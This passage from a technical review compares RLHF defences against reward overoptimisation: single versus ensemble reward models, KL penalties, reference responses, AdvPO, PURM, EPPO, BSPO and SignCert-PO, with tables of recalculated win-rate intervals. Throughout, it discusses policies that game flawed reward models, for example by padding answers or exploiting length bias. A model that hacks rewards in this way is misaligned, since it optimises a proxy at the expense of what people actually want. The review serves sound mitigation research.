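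References sampled from the starting model have a theoretical advantage over human-preferred answers when the objective includes a KL penalty. The starting model has zero penalty and zero reward relative to its own samples, so the best policy is still guaranteed to be at least as good as the references. A policy that copies human-preferred answers is penalized for diverging from the starting model. If the starting model gives such an answer a log-probability of −60, copying it incurs a KL divergence of 60 nats, which is a penalty of 3 points of reward at β = 0.05. The guarantee then allows the learned policy to be up to 3 points worse than the human-preferred references.

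### References without an adversary

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the average reward of reference responses in ordinary PPO. The starting model writes k responses to each prompt in advance, and PPO trains on the reward of the policy's response minus the average reward of those k responses.

Shen and colleagues argue that this penalises uncertainty. They consider a reward that is either 0 or 1, where the reward model wrongly gives a 1 to bad responses with probability c₀ and a 0 to good ones with probability c₁. If a policy writes good responses with probability p, its average reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. Subtracting the starting model's average, for which the probability is q, gives (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q). More errors do shrink this difference, but they shrink the effect of p on the original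 reward by the same factor. The subtraction only removes a constant for each prompt. (Their theorem gives a different formula, which can be non-zero even when the policy is still identical to the starting model and the average difference must be zero.)

Removing a constant can still make training less noisy. In their experiments, Llama models with 7 billion parameters competed against ordinary PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and people deciding the unclear cases. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, on about 100 prompts per task:

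| Samples per prompt (k) | HH harmlessness | HH helpfulness | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15.7 | +2.9 | +3.0 |
| 3 | +11.7 | +14.7 | +15.0 |
| 5 | +17.7 | +18.5 | +28.0 |

Each figure has a standard error of up to about nine points. On two of the tasks, a single sample seems too noisy to help much. The result for TL;DR was different under a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, with the method's win rate at 74% with one sample and 80% with five. The test varies the noise in the reference reward but not the quality of the references.

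Some of the gain may come from rescaling. After subtracting the reference's reward, Shen and colleagues multiply the result by the running average of the original reward divided by the running average of the new one. AdvPO uses a similar ratio. If the original rewards average 2.0 and the policy beats its references by 0.1 on average, the factor is 20. Unless the KL penalty is scaled up too, its effective weight falls to a twentieth. The factor also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. If every original reward were 4 points lower, the average would be −2.0 but the difference would still be 0.1, so the factor would be −20 and training would favor worse answers.

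Other methods turn the difference into a probability. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) averages σ(r − r_ref) over several references to get the predicted chance that the policy's answer beats a reference. Here the subtraction affects even ordinary reinforcement learning, because the slope of σ depends on the difference. The slope is 0.25 when the two answers have equal rewards, but only about 0.02 when either is four points ahead.

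In *Echo-N1* (2025), reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples when the reward used a reference response, and after about 3,000 when it was the same reward model's raw score. The references were high-scoring preferred answers. The reference-based reward was also limited to between 0 and 1, so the delay could be due to either the reference or the limit.

*Writing-RL* (2025) varied the quality of the references while training a model for long-form writing with a reward based on pairwise comparisons. When the references were the model's own earlier outputs, the model soon won almost every comparison and stopped improving. When the references were the best available answers, the model rarely won early on and training became unstable. Both results fit the shape of σ, which is nearly flat when one answer is much better than the other.

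None of these experiments varied the quality of the references used with an adversary. Zhang and colleagues attribute AdvPO's larger gains on TL;DR than on HH to better references, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. AdvPO's difference is linear, so it would not flatten out as the policy improved, but weak references could still hold the policy back because the penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from them.

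## Summarisation and dialogue results: one reward model against several

Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained against one reward model with policies trained against several, using human preferences from TL;DR and Anthropic HH. The single-model methods did better on both datasets, but each ensemble member was smaller than the single model, and several of the differences on HH are within sampling error. In later experiments with larger ensemble members, ensembles usually did better than a single model with no safeguard, but not clearly better than a single model with a KL penalty.

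### Seven policies trained on human preferences

The policies and the single reward model all started from LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained seven policies for each dataset:

- PPO against one 7-billion-parameter reward model
- PPO with references, which also subtracts the reward of reference responses
- AdvPO
- AdvPO without references
- the one-model penalty (LWUN-s in the paper), which lowers each response's reward according to the last-layer estimate U
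- the three-model penalty (ENS-s), which takes the mean score of three 3-billion-parameter reward models and subtracts a multiple of their variance
- the LoRA penalty (LoraEns), which penalises disagreement among five LoRA adapters

They then compared the policies' responses to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because its verdict sometimes depended on which response came first. If its two verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided.

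The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first policy in each row. The margin is wins minus losses. The paper has no confidence intervals, but the percentages and the number of prompts n are enough to calculate them. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses, the margin has a standard error of √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it.

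| Comparison | HH: win / tie / loss | HH margin (95% interval) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | TL;DR margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-model penalty v PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | +6.5 (−4.2 to 17.2) | 50 / 20 / 30 | +20 (2.9 to 37.1) |
| One-model penalty v three-model penalty | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | +8.5 (−3.1 to 20.1) | 64 / 8 / 26 | +38 (21.0 to 55.0) |
| AdvPO v PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | +11.0 (1.2 to 20.8) | 75 / 7 / 18 | +57 (41.8 to 72.2) |
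| AdvPO v PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | +10.5 (−0.2 to 21.2) | 55 / 6 / 39 | +16 (−2.7 to 34.7) |
| AdvPO v one-model penalty | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | +11.5 (0.8 to 22.2) | 67 / 3 / 30 | +37 (19.1 to 54.9) |
| AdvPO v LoRA penalty | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | +46.5 (35.5 to 57.5) | 84 / 0 / 16 | +68 (53.6 to 82.4) |
| AdvPO v three-model penalty | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | +12.5 (0.7 to 24.3) | 77 / 3 / 20 | +57 (41.3 to 72.7) |
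| AdvPO v AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | +6.0 (−5.3 to 17.3) | 74 / 9 / 17 | +57 (42.0 to 72.0) |

The paper reports an HH margin of 10.0 over PPO with references, but its win and loss figures give 10.5. The TL;DR figures for the one-model penalty against the three-model penalty add up to 98%, but the two missing points are too few to change the result.

On TL;DR, seven of the eight intervals exclude zero. On HH, four include zero and three more start less than 1.3 points above it, so only the win over the LoRA penalty is clear. If the 8.5-point margin over the three-model penalty had held with more prompts, about 370 would have been enough to exclude zero. The intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts, and a second training run with a different seed could have shifted any of the margins.

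The judging instructions may have affected the margins too. For TL;DR, both GPT-4 and the human judges were told to favour concise summaries, which would help any method that stopped the policy from exploiting a reward model's bias towards length. For HH, GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but the human judges were told to prefer more comprehensive answers.

### Is one large model better than three small ones?

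The one-model and three-model penalties both lower each response's score separately and without references, so comparing them is the closest the experiment comes to testing where the uncertainty estimate should come from. The one-model penalty won by 38 points on TL;DR and 8.5 on HH, though the HH margin could be due to chance.

However, the two methods also used different rewards. The single model had 7 billion parameters and each ensemble member had 3 billion, so the single model may have performed better because it scored responses more accurately, regardless of how well it estimated uncertainty. The ensemble members were also based on OpenLLaMA instead of LLaMA. The researchers could have separated the effect of the reward from that of the uncertainty estimate by keeping the 7-billion-parameter model's reward and taking only the penalty from the ensemble.

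AdvPO's results suggest that reward model size mattered. AdvPO beat plain PPO by 11 points on HH and 57 on TL;DR, and beat the three-model disagreement penalty by 12.5 and 57. Three small models with a disagreement penalty therefore seem to have done about as well as one large model with no uncertainty penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar when they averaged small reward models in best-of-n tests.

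Zhang and colleagues never trained a policy against the three 7-billion-parameter reward models from their detection test. They argue that an ensemble of that size uses too many resources for a fair comparison. That is reasonable for a developer with a fixed memory budget, who can use the result that one 7-billion-parameter model was a better choice than three with 3 billion parameters each. The result doesn't show whether a developer who can run several large models should use them.

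The LoRA penalty avoids the size problem because adapters can share one full-size network, but it did much worse than the three small models. On HH, AdvPO's margin was 46.5 points over the LoRA penalty and 11 over plain PPO, so the LoRA penalty probably made the policy worse than no uncertainty penalty. This conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' finding that the same kind of penalty removed overoptimisation on TL;DR. Zhang and colleagues tried both separately seeded adapters and the original method, and reported whichever did better on each dataset. Even so, the gap is so large that a poorly tuned penalty or weak adapters seem more likely to explain it than a general failure of LoRA ensembles.

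Checkpoint selection may also have favoured AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation reward for both methods, but for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Applying the same check to PPO would show how much of AdvPO's advantage came from stopping at a better point.

### What references and pessimism each contributed

AdvPO combines a pessimistic reward with reference responses. The experiment includes versions with either part removed, as well as plain PPO, which has neither. These are AdvPO's margins over each:

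| What the opponent lacks | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| References | +6.0 | +57 |
| Pessimism | +10.5 | +16 |
| Both | +11.0 | +57 |

On TL;DR, removing the references hurt performance far more than removing the pessimism. AdvPO without references appears to have done no better than plain PPO, since AdvPO beat both by the same margin. PPO with references came much closer to AdvPO, and the 16-point gap between them could be due to chance. With about 140 prompts instead of 100, the confidence interval for a gap of that size would have just excluded zero.

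Pessimism did help on TL;DR, where the one-model penalty beat plain PPO by 20 points without using references. AdvPO beat the one-model penalty by 37 points and its own version without references by 57, which suggests that, without references, penalising each response worked better than penalising the policy as a whole. In their theoretical argument, however, Zhang and colleagues present the policy-level penalty as an improvement on separate penalties. The 20-point gap between AdvPO's two wins has a margin of error of about 23 points if the two comparisons are independent, so it is only a hint. The paper does not directly compare the two policies trained without references, which would have tested the argument.

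The strong result for PPO with references is surprising, because subtracting the reward of fixed references should not change which policy is best in ordinary PPO. As in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the gain may have come from less noisy training or from rescaled rewards. Some of AdvPO's benefit from references may therefore not have depended on the adversary.

### The evidence on reference quality

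Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gains on TL;DR to better references. They describe the TL;DR references as of considerable quality and those in HH as noisy and uneven. Adding references to AdvPO produced a gain of 57 points on TL;DR and 6 on HH, a difference of 51 points with a margin of error of about 19. Ties do not explain this difference. When they are excluded, AdvPO with references beat the version without them in 81% of TL;DR comparisons and 54% of HH comparisons.

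But the datasets also differ in other ways, any of which could change how much references help. TL;DR's human labels are more consistent, so its reward model probably had fewer errors. The TL;DR policy also started from a model trained on summaries of the same kind of post, whereas the HH policy started from a model trained on ShareGPT conversations. References in the style of the HH data would therefore have pulled the HH policy away from its starting point while the KL penalty pulled it back.

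Zhang and colleagues found that references helped a great deal on TL;DR, but they did not test whether better references would help more. Testing this would require varying the references within one dataset, for example by training AdvPO on TL;DR once with the preferred summaries and once with the rejected ones.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from RPO, which adds imitation of reference responses to DPO. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they report that DPO beat the starting model in 65.9% of comparisons and RPO in 70.6%. They did not vary the quality of the reference responses either.

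### Five 8-billion-parameter models on dialogue

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of five separate, full-size reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on HH prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. For each method, the table gives the highest win rate during training, the step at which it occurred, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

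| Reward | Highest win rate | Step | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 49.1% | 640 | 82.9% |
| Five models, mean | 47.0% | 896 | 84.8% |
| Five models, WCO | 50.3% | 896 | 82.4% |
| Five models, UWO | 47.8% | 896 | 84.0% |
| Yan and colleagues' multi-head model | 40.7% | 832 | 81.4% |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) | 54.7% | 960 | 84.2% |

The policy started with a win rate of 14.6%, and every method improved it a great deal. Policies trained with the ensembles kept improving for 40% more steps than the policy trained with the single model, but their highest win rates were within about two percentage points of that policy's highest. A developer who stopped each run at its best checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from four extra reward models, though one who trained for a fixed number of steps might have gained more.

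Accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted how well the final policy performed. The ensemble mean ranked RewardBench responses most accurately, but its policy peaked below the single model's. WCO was less accurate than the ensemble mean, but its policy reached a higher peak.

PURM is a single reward model that learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward from ordinary comparisons. The uncertainty u of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses from recent training. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

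√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The policy trains on μ − 10u.

This penalty is not pessimistic in the usual sense. Suppose every response has σ = 1. A response whose mean reward matches all the others has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points, while one that scores four points higher has an overlap of e^(−2), about 0.14, and loses only 1.4. The penalty therefore increases the advantage of unusually high-scoring responses, which a pessimistic method should penalise. A response that scores four points below the others also loses only 1.4, so its final reward is higher than an average response's. With a larger σ, the overlap changes more slowly as scores move apart, and these effects are weaker.

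PURM still produced the best policy. Without the penalty, it performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, so the penalty contributed. Using σ directly as the uncertainty worked less well, and raising the weight from 10 to 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. The penalty may help by spreading out the rewards of typical responses, which would give the policy a clearer signal, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

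They also report that PURM recognised unfamiliar data better than the ensemble did. Its uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's standard deviation barely changed. PURM's figure for a dataset is the average overlap between responses in that dataset, so it rises whenever the model gives them similar scores. Similar scores could mean that the material is unfamiliar, or that the responses are equally good. The ensemble's standard deviation includes any differences between the members' additive constants, which is a different problem.

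### A KL penalty as the rival to an ensemble

An ensemble should also be compared with a KL penalty on a single reward model, the safeguard that takes the least compute. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. Their own method, EPPO, measures the policy instead of the reward model. It penalises changes from the starting model in energy loss, which is the total size of the values entering the policy's final layer minus the total size of the values leaving it. Energy loss rises during reinforcement learning, and it rises most on responses that exploit the reward.

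GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of each rival. The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses in percentage points, so a *smaller* figure means a stronger rival:

| Rival | HH helpful | HH harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| One model, PPO with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, WCO | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
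| Ensemble, UWO | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| Merged model (WARM) | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions that the policy was not trained on. Every ensemble did better than plain PPO on every benchmark. Pessimism also generally did better than averaging, with UWO outperforming the mean on all four benchmarks and WCO on three.

The KL penalty gave a single model much of the same protection. With the penalty, the single model was far better than any ensemble on harmlessness, about level with UWO on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm, and clearly worse than UWO on TL;DR. WARM beat the ensemble mean on every benchmark, came close to UWO on TL;DR, and did better than UWO on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

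These rankings are indirect, because GPT-4 never compared an ensemble's responses with a single model's. A method that loses to EPPO by less than another method does would not necessarily beat that method in a direct comparison. Human judges gave similar results to GPT-4, but the researchers used them only for the comparisons with the KL and length penalties. The researchers also tried five KL weights, whereas the ensembles seem to have used plain PPO with no KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles work best with a small one. An ensemble with a KL penalty might have beaten both.

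### Penalising unfamiliar text

Ensemble members can agree on a wrong score for text unlike their training data, so another approach is to detect such text directly. Dai and colleagues' Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) does this with one reward model. Turning a language model into a reward model normally involves removing the part that predicts the next token. BSPO keeps that part and trains it on the responses in the comparison data, so the same network gives a reward and estimates how likely each token would be in that data.

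During policy training, BSPO treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is below 1 in 10,000. It sets the estimated future reward for that token to −15, which is lower than any reward the policy could get. Supported tokens keep their normal value. The policy therefore learns to avoid wording that the comparison data would almost never contain, but can otherwise move far from its starting point.

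Dai and colleagues first checked whether the proxy reward model is less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. They collected responses from three PPO runs and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 72–76% of pairs when the PPO response contained only supported tokens, but on only 58–62%, not far above chance, when it contained an unsupported token. This is stronger evidence than showing that a signal rises over a training run, because it shows that unsupported tokens help separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

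The test could count a correct but rare name as unsupported and could pass an overrated answer made of common phrases. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well, but learning was slower at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million.

In a simulation with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The members had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy had 7 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold reward at every reward model size, while most of the other methods overoptimised. The UWO policy's answers grew almost to the maximum length, as plain PPO's did, while the WCO policy's answers were shorter. The length of the UWO answers suggests that all four reward models tended to score long answers higher.

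A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original labels of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are win rates for policies after 79 and 158 training steps:

| Policy | Against the starting model, step 79 | Against the starting model, step 158 | Against PPO at the same step, step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one model | 50.8% | 46.8% | – |
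| WCO ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| BSPO, one model | 57.5% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

PPO ended slightly worse than the model it started from. The WCO ensemble largely avoided this decline but improved little on the starting model, whereas BSPO kept improving and won 56.8% of comparisons with WCO at step 158. The reported win rates are close to multiples of 1/504, which would fit about 250 prompts. The margin of error would then be roughly six points, so chance could explain the ensemble's lead over PPO but not BSPO's lead over PPO.

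### Tests from 2026

The experiments so far trained policies with PPO, but many newer training runs use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, so an overrated response can also damage the training signal for the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example in which a user asks for a brief tip. In a group of four responses with an average reward of 9, a padded answer gets 20 and a good, concise one gets 8. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the padded answer gets +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely. A penalty that lowered the padded answer's score enough would correct both rescaled rewards.

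Ono and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to compare an ensemble, AdvPO, BSPO and their own method, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO multiplies each response's effect on the policy by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ measures how robust the reward model's judgement of the response is and ε sets the level of caution. With ε = 0.5, a response with Δ = 2 keeps 75% of its effect and one with Δ = 0.5 has none. A response with Δ = 0.25 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect on the policy.

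The experiments used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, with a gold reward model as the judge. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of a UWO ensemble, AdvPO and BSPO. This is further evidence that a single reward model can compete with several. However, SignCert-PO's developers ran the comparison and set up the competing methods themselves, as was also the case with AdvPO, PURM, EPPO and BSPO.

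Zhang and colleagues suggested testing AdvPO on models with around 70 billion parameters. In the policy comparisons by Sun, Miao, Dai and their colleagues, no reward model had more than 8 billion.

### Results by benchmark

The table includes only comparisons between one reward model and several. For the energy-loss experiment, it uses UWO throughout, and the result is inferred from each method's margin against EPPO.

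| Benchmark | One reward model | Several reward models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 7B, last-layer penalty | Three 3B, variance penalty | One model ahead by 38 points (Zhang and colleagues) |
| TL;DR | 8B, KL penalty | Ensemble, UWO | Ensemble ahead, indirectly (Miao and colleagues) |
| HH | 7B, last-layer penalty | Three 3B, variance penalty | One model ahead by 8.5 points, within sampling error (Zhang and colleagues) |
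| HH | 8B, no uncertainty penalty | Five 8B, UWO or WCO | Peak win rates of 49.1% for one model, 47.8% for UWO and 50.3% for WCO (Sun and colleagues) |
| HH | 8B, PURM | Five 8B, UWO or WCO | One model ahead, with a peak of 54.7% (Sun and colleagues) |
| HH helpful | 8B, KL penalty | Ensemble, UWO | About level, indirectly (Miao and colleagues) |
| HH harmless | 8B, KL penalty | Ensemble, UWO | One model ahead, indirectly (Miao and colleagues) |
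| AlpacaFarm | 8B, KL penalty | Ensemble, UWO | About level, indirectly (Miao and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | 7B, no uncertainty penalty | Ensemble, WCO | Ensemble won 54.0%, probably within sampling error (Dai and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | 7B, BSPO | Ensemble, WCO | One model won 56.8% (Dai and colleagues) |
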